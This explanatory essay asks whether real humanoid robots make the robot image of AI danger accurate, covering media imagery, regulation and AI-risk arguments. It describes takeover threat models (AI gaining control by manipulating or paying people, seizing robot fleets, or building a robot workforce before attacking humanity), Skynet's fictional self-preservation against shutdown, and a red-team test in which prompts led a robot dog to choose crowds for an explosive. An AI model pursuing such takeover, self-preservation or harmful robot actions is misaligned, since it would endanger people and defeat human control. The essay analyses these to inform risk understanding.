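# Do real humanoid robots make the robot image of AI danger more accurate?

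## What the robot image says about AI, and what would make it accurate

The robot image is the depiction of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) as a physical machine, usually human-shaped. It appears in films, news pictures and stock image libraries. The best-known example is James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*, in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a robot sent from the future to kill Sarah Connor before she gives birth to the man who will lead a rebellion against the machines. The World Economic Forum's *Return of the killer robots* recounts that she defeats it.

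Many news pictures resemble the film. In *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, Nadibaidze (2024) found that writing on military AI is illustrated with white or metallic humanoids that hold guns, press nuclear buttons or march in troops, often with red eyes. Some outlets add a caption saying that real killer robots do not look like this. The image also accompanies stories that do not involve robots. In 2022 a Google employee claimed that LaMDA, a program that converses in text, was sentient. According to Chubb and Çetin (2022), in *We need better AI imagery for better science communication*, the robot-uprising pictures that ran with the story most commonly showed the Terminator. *Robots and Code*, a case study of German quality media in 2024, reports the same practice, particularly in articles on the dangers of AI.

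Researchers have long called robot images of AI danger misleading, because an AI system can do harm through networks and people without a body. Since 2024, though, manufacturers have put humanoid robots into series production, and developers have begun using general-purpose AI models to control them. Whether this makes the robot image more accurate depends on which claims a viewer takes from it and on what "accurate" means.

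### Basic terms

*Embodied AI* is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine it controls, such as a self-driving car. A chatbot runs on physical computers but isn't embodied, because it doesn't sense or move anything around them. A *humanoid robot* has a torso, two arms and a roughly human layout, and it usually stands on two legs. A self-driving car is embodied AI without being humanoid, and a humanoid robot isn't embodied AI if a person controls its every movement remotely.

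*Misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. "Goal" here means only a result that the system's behaviour steers towards. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an explainer from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on technological risk, gives the example of a heat-seeking missile. The simplest way to describe its flight is to say that it has the goal of hitting a target, and the danger to a person it is chasing does not depend on whether it feels anything. Misalignment does not require hatred either. The explainer compares it to people building a hydroelectric dam that floods an anthill, even though they have nothing against ants.

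*AI takeover* means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. The Future of Life Institute argues that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, so people might lose control if they are no longer the smartest beings on the planet. The definition covers any method, including robot armies, but the Institute thinks an internet connection would be enough.

### Five claims in one picture

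Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that people argue for or against a story by its short label, such as *The Matrix*, and never examine its many details one at a time. People can make the same mistake with the robot image, which contains at least five claims about dangerous AI. Some of those claims may be right while others are wrong.

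1. AI comes in a body. The dangerous system is a machine that stands in one place and acts from there. This is true of a self-driving car and false of LaMDA.
2. The body is human-shaped. "Metalhead", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, has a dog-like machine that hunts people, so it keeps claim 1 and drops this one. An armed drone does the same outside fiction.
3. The harm is physical violence by that body. The machine shoots, strikes or crushes someone. A humanoid robot in a home might instead do harm by sending its camera pictures to a stranger, and then claims 1 and 2 hold while claim 3 fails.
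4. The danger is visible. Red eyes and a gun give warning. A robot with a faulty or tampered control program may look exactly like a safe one.
5. Each body holds one mind, so destroying the body ends the threat. If the same program runs in a thousand machines, or on a distant server that steers them all, wrecking one machine leaves the rest as dangerous as before.

Claims 2, 3 and 5 assume that the AI has a body, so they are false if claim 1 is false. If it does have one, each can be true or false independently of the others. Any of the five claims may also be true of some AI systems and false of others, so the useful question is often how much of the danger a claim describes.

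The Terminator films themselves do not support all five. In the films, Skynet, an AI system, is behind the robots. According to VICE's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong*, Skynet turned on its creators and launched a pre-emptive nuclear strike after it saw that they planned to shut it down. McInnes (2019), in *The Future of War*, describes Skynet as the main but hidden antagonist of the series. In the story, then, the threat begins in software that nobody sees, missiles do the worst violence, and Skynet keeps running when one robot is lost. This is why the heroes of the second film set out to destroy the computer chip from which Skynet would develop. News editors used the robot from these films rather than Skynet, perhaps because Skynet had no visible form to print.

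### Two meanings of "accurate"

An image can be accurate as a depiction, if the thing it shows exists, or as a guide, if it leads viewers to correct beliefs about where danger lies.

Critics of AI pictures have made both kinds of complaint. In *Better Images of AI*, a handbook based on workshops and round tables with over 100 experts, Dihal and Duarte (2023) advise against illustrating medical AI with a humanoid robot carrying a stethoscope, because no such technology exists or is likely to. This complaint is about depiction, and an engineer could in principle answer it by building the robot. Dihal and Duarte also warn that pictures of androids with guns mislead audiences about the appearance of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Building one working armed android would not answer this second complaint, because the picture would still direct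 attention to the wrong object as long as most such weapons had some other form.

An image can therefore show something real and still mislead readers about the danger being reported. Maggie Mustaklem of the Oxford Internet Institute argues in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* that nobody would put a photograph of a pear above an article about apples, yet editors put robots above articles about large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The same problem would arise if an editor ran a genuine photograph of a humanoid robot in a car factory above a report on a fraudster who used a chatbot to write convincing emails to pensioners. A reader who remembered the picture would associate the fraud with a machine that has arms, and would be no better prepared for the next fraudulent email.

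A picture can also show the right kind of danger but mislead people about its size. When the sixth Terminator film came out, a BBC article cited by the World Economic Forum raised the possibility that it might give audiences an irrational fear of AI, as *Jaws* did of sharks. Someone who has seen *Jaws* can correctly believe that sharks exist and sometimes kill swimmers, and still badly overestimate the risk of going into the water.

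An inaccurate depiction can also be a useful guide. No system like Skynet has ever launched a nuclear war, but a viewer who concludes from the Terminator films that software with access to weapons deserves more worry than any single robot has arguably learned something true.

It is harder to establish how strongly pictures shape beliefs. AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* cites a survey of the British public in which 25% of respondents defined AI as robots, and attributes this partly to how the media represent AI. The finding is some years old and does not isolate the cause. News pictures, films and toy robots could each have produced the same answer.

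Real humanoid robots make the image more accurate as a depiction as soon as factories ship them, but the image becomes a better guide to the danger of AI only if robots also come to account for a substantial part of the harm that AI does or might do.

### Why a match would not show foresight

If humanoid robots one day injure people in large numbers, that alone would not show that Cameron saw it coming, because there is good reason to think that film-makers would have shown humanoid robots even if the danger had lain elsewhere.

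The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report from workshops held in 2017 and 2018, gives three explanations for the human shape of fictional AI. People regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings, including gods and angels, in human form. They also imagine intelligent machines doing human work. Finally, film and television need bodies, because the simplest way to put a machine into a human drama is to have an actor play it. None of these explanations concerns where the danger from AI lies. The need for bodies applies to still pictures too. Getty Images' *From Humanoid to Human* describes AI as a difficult visual subject because it is invisible.

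Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little such pictures can tell anyone. Compare two hypotheses: that the danger from AI lies mainly in robot bodies, and that it lies mainly in software. The evidence is that films show dangerous AI as robots. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(films show robots | danger in bodies) ÷ P(films show robots | danger in software).

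The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Nobody has measured the two probabilities, but 0.9 and 0.85 are reasonable illustrations, since film-makers need something visible to film whichever hypothesis is true. These values give a ratio of about 1.06. Someone who gave the two hypotheses equal chances before considering films should then put the danger-in-bodies hypothesis at about 51%.

The second probability is open to dispute, because films sometimes portray AI without a robot. HAL, the villain of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a ship's computer with a soothing voice. The Entity, the AI in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, appears as a swirling pattern of white light with a recurring sound, according to Dark Horizons' *McQuarrie Talks Changing M:I-7's Entity*. But the film-makers also gave it a human villain, Gabriel, to act on its behalf, according to GamesRadar's piece on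 the film's cast. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Wright, 2022) summarises a study by Osawa and colleagues of science fiction more broadly, which found that human-like AI was the most common of four types, though two of the others have little human appearance. The bodiless AIs that the Royal Society lists all come from prose: a short story by E. M. Forster, a novel by Robert Heinlein and the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks. These are only a few cases, but they are what one would expect if films used robots because they need something to show, rather than because of the nature of the danger.

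The table shows how the result changes if film-makers are readier to show software danger as software. The first probability stays at 0.9 throughout.

| P(films show robots, if danger is in software) | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 50% becomes | A prior of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% | 21% |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.30 | 3 | 75% | 43% |

Films would be informative only in the case shown in the bottom row, where film-makers show a robot in fewer than a third of the worlds where the danger is software. The Terminator series is evidence against a figure that low, because its makers imagined a danger that began in software and still put a robot on the poster.

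A hundred robot films provide little more evidence than one, because they all need something to photograph and they borrow from one another. If the films were independent, and each had a ratio of 1.06, the ratios would multiply to odds of roughly 300 to 1.

The same calculation applies to whether film-makers have foresight. If dangerous humanoid robots arrive, film-makers who had foreseen them would have shown robots with a probability close to 1, and film-makers with no foresight would have done so with a probability of about 0.9. The ratio is 1.11, so a person who had thought it 10% likely that film-makers could foresee such things should raise that estimate to 11%.

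Real robots could also match film robots for other reasons. If engineers give robots a human layout because they want them to do human work, then robots in films and factories resemble each other for the second of the Royal Society's reasons. The Royal Society also observes that stories about AI can inspire people who work in the field, so an engineer who grew up on robot films may build what she saw in them.

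A likelihood ratio near 1 means that the idea's appearance in films is no evidence that robots will be dangerous or that they will be harmless. Yudkowsky's advice about fictional cases was to argue the issue in its own right, which for the robot image means looking at the machines.

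## The case that robot pictures still mislead

Two groups argue that robot pictures mislead the public about AI, and neither has to deny that humanoid robots now exist. Researchers who study AI takeover argue that a dangerous AI would not need a robot, so the pictures draw attention to the wrong thing. Critics of news and stock images argue that most AI systems in the news have no body, so illustrating an article with a robot misinforms readers even if the robot is real.

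The groups dislike the same picture for nearly opposite reasons, so a reader can accept one group's case and reject the other's. The Future of Life Institute complains that articles with an armed, evil-looking robot describe the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about. Dihal and Duarte complain that pictures of humanoids deep in thought reinforce unrealistic fears of "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, and overshadow present concerns.

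### Why a dangerous AI might not need a robot

The Future of Life Institute cites a headline in which Stephen Hawking warns about the rise of robots. It says such articles contain up to three mistaken ideas: that AI must be conscious to be dangerous, that it must be evil to be dangerous, and that the danger comes from robots. Its argument against the third has four steps.

1. Control comes from intelligence more than from strength, as people's control of tigers illustrates.
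2. A system much more intelligent than people could gain control by doing better what people already do through computers. It could outsmart financial markets, make inventions, manipulate political leaders and design weapons. An internet connection would be enough for this.
3. Some plans need hands. A system that had grown rich could pay people to act for it or manipulate them into doing so, and they would not have to know whom they were serving.
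4. The system would therefore be dangerous even if the laws of physics made robots impossible.

The last step, imagining the world without any robots, is a useful test of the robot image. If most of the danger would remain, a picture of a robot shows the wrong object, however realistic the robot looks.

AI-risk researchers also make the argument for systems no more capable than people. Suppose an AI system can do whatever a skilled person can do from a computer at home. Training it takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the company that trained it could run a great many copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, puts the number at millions for the powerful models he expects. Millions of skilled remote workers with a common goal could earn money, recruit human allies, and rent servers and buildings in those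 allies' names. People would have reason to fear a hostile population of that size and skill on another planet, even if it could reach Earth only through the internet.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online supplement *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, they compare an AI on its owner's servers to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. An AI that can talk to users could pay, blackmail or trick them into helping, or simply ask. They add that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

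### What the argument leaves open

The tiger example is weaker than it looks, because people control tigers with their hands as well as their brains. They build fences and carry guns. Since people already have bodies and tools, the example is little evidence of what intelligence could do without them.

The jailed crime boss is a better comparison, since he does act through others. But he built his organisation while he was free, and his subordinates already know and fear him. An AI would have to recruit from inside the prison. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence that this might be easy. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, many users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to win supporters. But demanding a product's return is very different from carrying out its plans, and how far people could do the work of robots is a separate question.

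A larger problem is that the argument shows only that an AI could do great harm without robots. Critics of the robot image also need it to show that robots would add nothing to the danger. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hostile AI has a 20% chance of taking over in a world without robots and a 30% chance in a world full of them. The AI could take over without robots, but they would still account for a third of the risk in the second world.

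How much robots add depends on how capable the system is. If a superhuman AI would succeed 95% of the time without robots, they could raise that by at most five percentage points. The Institute assumes such a system, which is the case where robots matter least. A weaker system that couldn't outwit markets or governments would have fewer ways to get physical work done, so controlling a few thousand robots might help it more.

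AI-risk researchers accept that robots could help a dangerous AI. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI could take over robots by hacking or by deceiving people, and companies might voluntarily put AI in charge of whole fleets. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that the longer AI takes to become highly capable, the more robots there will be for it to take over. If they are right, the robot image should become less misleading each year until such an AI arrives.

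Amodei gives machines even more prominence. He calls the lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to his view that powerful AI could take over the world. His first reply is that such AI could seize existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could also speed up robotics research or build robots. His second is that physical presence may not be necessary, since people often act on behalf of someone they have never met. He mentions only in a footnote that AI could pay or manipulate people. Fortune (2026) picked up on the machines, reporting his phrase "a fleet of robots" as "an army of robots".

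Some harms, such as crushing someone's hand, require a body. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes how digital faults and attacks can cause physical harm once AI controls a machine. The Institute's argument is about humans losing control over the future, and it doesn't apply to such injuries.

Specialists who assess AI risk for governments nevertheless write little about robots. Over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries, guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its chapter on risks has about seven pages each on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and influence and manipulation, and eight on loss of control, but no section on robots.

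The report's scope is part of the explanation. It covers general-purpose AI and the risks that arise at the frontier of its abilities, so it leaves out a factory arm that hits a worker because of a faulty sensor. Bengio and colleagues also list reasoning about physical space among the things leading systems still did badly in February 2026, when the report was published. An assessment of the same models a few years later might need a section on robots. The page counts are good evidence of what specialists feared most from general-purpose AI in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about embodied AI.

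### What critics of news pictures ask for

Critics of news pictures judge a picture by whether it fits its story, which doesn't require any theory of AI takeover. Dihal and Duarte propose four criteria in their guide for Better Images of AI, a project that has collected and commissioned alternative pictures since 2021.

*Honesty* means the picture shows only what the AI system can do. *Humanity* means it shows the people who make and use AI, without making the AI look human. *Necessity* means considering whether the story needs a picture of AI, since a picture of agriculture may suit an article about AI in agriculture better. *Specificity* means the picture matches the type of technology or impact the story discusses. Dihal and Duarte note that generic androids often illustrate systems that involve no robots.

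They also give reasons for avoiding human-like pictures, and some of the factual ones are now weaker. They wrote in 2023 that even robots that run on AI tend not to look human. Series production of humanoids has since made exceptions more common. But the claim was about most AI robots, and it may well still be true, because every robot vacuum cleaner that recognises furniture is an AI robot that doesn't look human.

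The view that a humanoid medical robot with a stethoscope is unlikely ever to exist looks less secure now that factories make humanoid bodies. AI Myths' *AI = shiny humanoid robots*, a page on a website that corrects misconceptions about AI, gives a different reason for doubt. A robot could have a sensor built in, so it would not need a stethoscope, a keyboard or headphones. This is convincing for a machine with a single task, but a general-purpose humanoid would work among tools designed for people, and using a stethoscope might be cheaper than adding a new sensor for every job. Still, a hospital might not want such a machine to examine patients, and most medical AI might remain software that reads scans and records.

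Another premise, about ability rather than bodies, has held up less well. Dihal and Duarte warn against pictures of humanoids working on difficult maths problems at a blackboard, because they encourage unrealistic expectations of human-like intelligence. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The mathematics in the picture is therefore now realistic, but the robot and the blackboard are still irrelevant, because the systems solved the problems without either. This supports the AI-risk researchers' view that AI can become much more capable without a body.

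Maggie Mustaklem's remark to the Reuters Institute that there are "no robots anywhere near large language models" also needs qualifying. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Inspect Robots*, observe that general-purpose language models are increasingly able to control robots. They built a framework for testing models with robots and used it to evaluate six robot control policies based on frontier language models. A photograph of a robot would suit an article about those tests, so an editor has to consider what the system does in the story rather than which model it uses.

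The effect of real robots on the criteria is easiest to see by comparing two articles that use the same genuine photograph of a humanoid lifting a part in a car factory.

| Criterion | Article about humanoids in car factories | Article about a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Met, if the robot did the task without a hidden human operator | Not met: a chatbot lifts nothing |
| Humanity | Partly met, if engineers or workers are also in the picture | Not met |
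| Necessity | Met: the machine is the subject | Not met: a picture of the people affected would do |
| Specificity | Met | Not met |

Ten years ago, an editor would have had trouble finding a genuine photograph for the first article. The verdicts on the second would have been the same. AI Myths states the resulting rule that an article should not carry a picture of a humanoid robot unless it is explicitly about humanoid robots.

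Dihal and Duarte's humanity criterion is hard to apply to real humanoid robots. They ask that AI not look human, but an honest photograph of such a robot has to show the human shape its manufacturer chose. Their underlying concern was that human-like pictures hide the people responsible for a system. An editor can address this by including those people in the frame, along with anyone who controls the robot remotely.

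People were also misusing pictures of real robots well before series production began. AI Myths shows a university's post about AI in insurance illustrated with Nao, a programmable humanoid that anyone could photograph at the time. The site objects to the picture because insurance software has nothing to do with robots, not because of anything about Nao itself.

### How common robot pictures are

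Robots did not dominate pictures of AI in six German national quality newspapers and magazines, according to the most careful count available, although critics often write as if they dominate such pictures. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, covers 2019 and the year from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. It examines 818 images from 589 illustrated articles with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline or subtitle. Three trained coders recorded the objects in each image, and one image could contain several, such as a person and a robot.

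People were the most common object in both periods, at 44% and then 45%, and were usually the article's protagonists. The share of robots fell from 16% to 7%, while that of computers rose from 9% to 13%. Only 8% of the later articles on generative AI, which produces text or images, had a robot picture. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that journalists who had used ChatGPT began to think of AI as an everyday computer program.

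These percentages are shares of objects, not of images. The coders found 67 robots in the 668 later images, so at most about one image in ten contained a robot. The figures for 2019 imply about 35 robots in 150 images, so at most 23% of those images contained one. The number of printed robots almost doubled while their share fell, because the papers published more than four times as many pictures of AI. A regular reader may have seen more robots after ChatGPT than before, and 97% of them were humanoid.

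Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues conclude that pictures rarely clashed with the text, but they judged some cases generously. They consider robot pictures largely suitable for articles on reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system through rewards, because engineers typically apply it to robots. But developers also use it to train game-playing programs and language models, which have no body. The conclusion also covers only the quality press up to October 2023. Even if mismatches are rare overall, they could still be more common in articles on the dangers of AI, and *Robots and Code* found that robot pictures appear especially in those articles.

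Other collections contain far more robots. In *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) used software to group similar pictures from AITopics, an AI news website. According to a summary by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, robots were the most common type and became more common between 2015 and 2019. This finding and the German study's can both be right, because the two studies used different sources, years and methods.

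Stock libraries and image generators have shown robots more often than the German papers did. In an early test of Stable Diffusion, AI Snake Oil made 20 pictures for each of four prompts about AI, and over 90% of the pictures for every prompt contained humanoids. A search for "artificial intelligence" on the stock site Shutterstock returned humanoids or robots in 11 of the first 20 results. The test is now old, and 20 search results are a small sample. But the gap between 55% on Shutterstock and at most 10% in the German papers is still wide enough to suggest that well-staffed newsrooms avoid the available robot pictures, mainly by printing photographs of people.

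### What viewers infer from them

The critics' case depends on how pictures affect viewers, and there is little experimental evidence about this. Research on news images in general gives some reason to expect an effect. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite findings that people process pictures quickly and remember them easily, and that pictures often outweigh text when the two conflict.

Pictures of AI did not influence opinion about it in an experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), according to the abstract of *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. The experiment, run within a nationally representative online survey, varied both the pictures participants saw (virtual assistants, personal robots, menacing AIs from films, or none) and the text they read, which presented AI as either social progress or a Pandora's box. Participants then gave their opinions about developing, funding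 and banning AI. Those who had read the social-progress text supported AI more than those who had read the Pandora's-box text.

The text changed participants' opinions, which shows that the experiment could detect a change. This makes the result for the images more informative, because if neither had changed opinions, the questions might have been too insensitive. The experiment is evidence against the idea that one frightening robot picture turns people against AI.

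However, the experiment doesn't test whether robot pictures mislead. A participant could end up believing that AI comes in robot bodies without changing their support for AI funding. The experiment also measured the effect of a single exposure, whereas critics worry about years of similar pictures. Bingaman and colleagues ran it before ChatGPT gave most people any direct experience of a bodiless AI.

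More recent work has focused on words. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a packet that described an AI system in either human-like or plain terms. Another group read articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI, to check whether one reading session could shift opinions at all.

The same design would work for pictures. Researchers could give everyone the same article about a chatbot used for fraud and vary only the image above it: a film robot, a photograph of a real humanoid, or a screen with a fraudulent email. They would then need to ask about readers' beliefs, such as where they think the system is, what it can do, and how they might come across it. Comparing the first two groups would show whether a picture of a real robot misleads readers less than a picture of a fictional one.

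## The case that real robots make the picture partly true

Three arguments suggest that the robot image is partly true. The first comes from a writer defending comparisons with *The Terminator*. The other two come from people writing about the dangers of robots rather than pictures of them.

### What *The Terminator* gets right

In 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast that AI risk doesn't look much like *The Terminator*, and she ridiculed the idea of robots that come to loathe humanity. The blogger skluug disagreed in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022), reducing the case for worrying about AI to two claims, that people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Since both claims are true of Skynet, skluug argued, people who ask whether the film could really happen should be told that it could, apart from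 the time travel.

Skynet acts to protect itself rather than out of hatred, as skluug points out, so Piper's complaint about loathing doesn't fit the film. In the first film, a character explains that Skynet saw all people as a threat. AI-risk researchers worry about the same motive. They use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves, since a system that is off achieves none of its goals.

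The film leaves out superintelligence. Its machines never do anything especially clever, and people have a fair chance against them. According to skluug, this difference makes the real risk "worse than Terminator", so it is not a good reason to call the comparison alarmist.

Some experts expect a less sudden disaster than the one in *The Terminator*, but their scenarios can be closer to the film than they sound. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described AI systems that seek influence. A Vox article took "influence" to mean persuasion and argued from this that an AI disaster wouldn't look like the film. Christiano replied that he also meant influence over resources, with control of the military as a central example.

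There is also a practical argument. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who recalled that two disaster films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, coincided with growing political support for work on asteroids. There are far more films about AI to draw on. But viewers who left the asteroid films worried about large rocks were worried about the real danger, whereas viewers of *The Terminator* may leave worried about androids. Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating the asteroid success with other catastrophic risks.

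Readers of the post objected that the film places the danger in robot bodies and shows people winning physical fights against them, when the danger comes from intelligence and a fight might never take place. In a follow-up, skluug conceded that ignoring the robots had been the most glaring hole in the argument, and called a takeover by humanoid robots a particularly unlikely route. skluug still defended the comparison as memorable, because a robot uprising is easy to picture and a listener who hears only that AI risk is "not like Terminator" may remember nothing. skluug also clarified that the comparison applied to threats to humanity's survival, not to biased algorithms or other everyday harms.

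Real humanoids weaken the readers' objection only slightly, because it was about how much of the danger lies in androids, not whether androids exist. The two statements in skluug's argument don't mention bodies, so they were as plausible before humanoids went into series production as they are now.

Real robots could still help persuade people who think a program can't hurt anyone because it has no arms. A demonstration of an AI model moving a robot's arms directly counters that objection, but it may also leave them thinking that AI without arms is safe.

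News coverage can add to the confusion. New Kerala's *AI at 'Terminator' Moment* (June 2026) combined a viral video of a dancing robot hitting a boy in China with a warning from Anthropic that AI could build its own successor. Telangana Today's *From ‘terminator’ to reality?* (2026) used the Terminator comparison for a story about disinformation and AI-driven warfare. A robot hitting a bystander and AI building its successor are very different problems, but a reader who sees them under one headline could easily conclude that the robot hit the boy because AI is getting out of control.

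### Harm from the robots themselves

Robots could also make the image more accurate by hurting people without any AI takeover. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, divide the risks of embodied AI into four classes. The four hypothetical examples below are theirs.

| Class | What it covers | Example | Does it resemble the robot image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate and accidental injury | A humanoid puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table, and the glass falls and breaks | Partly: the body does the damage, but it isn't attacking anyone |
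| Informational | Loss of privacy, misinformation | A home robot feeds its owner misinformation while it folds the laundry | No |
| Economic | Lost jobs, inequality, concentration of power | A wealthy businesswoman buys a fleet of humanoids, while people without capital have to rent theirs | No |
| Social | Bias, unclear liability, lack of trust, emotional attachment | Someone falls in love with a robot and is distraught when its memory is reset | No |

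Only the physical risks resemble the picture. Perlo and colleagues expect human-like features to strengthen people's attachment to robots, so the human shape may matter most for the social risks. An image of a humanoid with a gun doesn't show that attachment.

Deliberate injury is the closest match to the robot image. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) describes tests in which he and colleagues used text prompts to get AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things. In one trial, they got a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds as the best places for an explosive device. This supports the claims that dangerous AI can have a body and that the body can do violence, but the robot was four-legged, not humanoid. Armed robots would match the image better. Perlo and colleagues deal mainly with civilian uses, but they note that militaries already use AI-controlled drones to kill and that fully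 autonomous military robots are not yet common in combat.

Perlo and colleagues argue that a body makes some of these risks worse and more immediate, as when a surgical robot malfunctions during an operation. They accept that the overlap with the risks of language models is considerable, and even call "embodied AI" partly a marketing term. This gives some support to a sceptic who says that a safe model would make a safe robot.

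Barez, one of Perlo's co-authors, points out that the movement that pours boiling water from a kettle is the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A filter that checks instructions for dangerous requests would not flag "pour the water". Whether the action is safe depends on where the child is, which the robot has to see and understand in time.

Barez contrasts this with chatbot safety, which he calls absolute because a chatbot shouldn't give anyone a bomb recipe. That overstates the difference, since the right answer to a question about drug doses can also depend on who is asking. A better distinction is that the child can't check anything before the water lands, while someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can often check it before acting on it.

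### Gaps in the rules for humanoids

Perlo and colleagues reviewed existing rules in the US, the EU and the UK, and found that they suit machines with a limited job in a limited place. Self-driving cars, for example, usually stay on roads. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", a rule that is easier to apply to a welding arm than to a humanoid that can do any chore in any home.

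Several of the gaps they identify affect humanoids directly:

- **Certification.** No thorough process exists for certifying robots that move freely through homes, shops and schools, and it is unclear which regulator should be responsible.
- **Testing.** Few benchmarks measure the safety of embodied AI, and the law doesn't require their use.
- **Monitoring.** Rules on watching robots after sale, and on recording what they did before an accident, are vague.
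- **Liability.** The user, the manufacturer and the developer of the AI model could each be responsible for an injury.
- **Attachment.** Hardly any rules deal with emotional dependence on robots.

Perlo and colleagues complained that the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, overlapped in confusing ways. The EU addressed this in July 2026 by amending both laws through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now go into the Machinery Regulation, so a manufacturer should in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two.

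Those requirements don't exist yet. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them, and the Machinery Regulation applies only from 20 January 2027. According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), the new requirements must reflect the AI Act's duties on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. This should narrow the monitoring gap in the EU. EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply in full in the meantime.

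Technical standards for two-legged robots are also unfinished. The engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. Cutting the power makes a factory arm safer, but a humanoid has to keep balancing, so without power it could fall on the person who pressed the stop button. Barez wants robots to have a physical emergency brake that works even when the AI fails. On a humanoid, such a brake would also have to keep the machine upright or lower it gently.

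The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is working on the problem, but its standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would mean completion in 2028.

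Even once finished, the standard as drafted would cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It would also exclude robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so a humanoid that a person steers remotely could fall outside it even in a factory.

Home robots come under ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. Perlo and colleagues cite the new edition as a 2025 standard, but it was still awaiting approval in June 2026. It may not help much once approved. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the update covers hazard identification and risk assessment but includes no limits, testing methods or enforcement mechanism. The certification and testing gaps therefore remain largely open for humanoids in homes. Liability is also unsettled. Barez wrote in June 2026 that the laws that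 seem to apply were untested in such cases.

Missing rules are weak evidence of great danger, however. Lawmakers may have written little about household humanoids because few households have one. Perlo and colleagues argue that embodied AI brings some risks of its own and needs rules that address them, but they don't claim that humanoids are the main danger from AI. They also acknowledge that short battery life and limited movement reduce those risks for now.

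### Robots as a condition for outliving humanity

In the third argument, robots have a role in the worst outcome, human extinction. Alexey Turchin makes this argument in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, roughly as follows.

1. An AI needs a constant supply of electricity, and people keep that supply running.
2. An AI could rule the world through people, without killing them and without any robots.
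3. It could also kill everyone without robots, but then the power would fail and the AI would stop working too.
4. An AI that wanted to rule a world without people would therefore first need machines that could replace human workers.

The finished system would be what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she describes it as AI with the factories, mines and robots to maintain and expand itself without human labour.

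Turchin considers nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves, the best candidate for the job, ahead of ordinary robots, because an AI could build it quickly and in secret. But many people find both nanotechnology and superintelligence improbable, so he asks what could happen without either. In his scenario, an AI gains control of one country through human puppets, builds a robot workforce there, and then attacks everyone else with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones. The workforce would probably include humanoids, "not as weapons but as operators of human machinery".

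If Turchin is right, robots matter because they would change an AI's incentives. An AI that depends on human workers has a reason to keep them alive. Robots that can run power stations and chip factories would remove that reason, even if they never use weapons. Humanoids would therefore add much more to the danger than the number of people they injure suggests.

The argument supports the first two claims of the robot image, with qualifications. Dangerous AI would need bodies, though the AI itself could run in a distant data centre and use the robots for physical work. Some of those bodies would probably be human-shaped, since the world's trucks, tools and control rooms are built for people. But the argument does not support the third claim, that the robot body does the violence. In Turchin's scenario, germs, bombs and drones kill people, while the humanoids keep the infrastructure running.

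An accurate picture of the scenario might show a humanoid checking a turbine. That scene might be hard to photograph, because Turchin expects the AI to hide its robots at first and to build underground where it can. Skynet's nuclear strike also looks like a poor plan by his reasoning, since a nuclear war could destroy the power stations and chip factories an AI needs.

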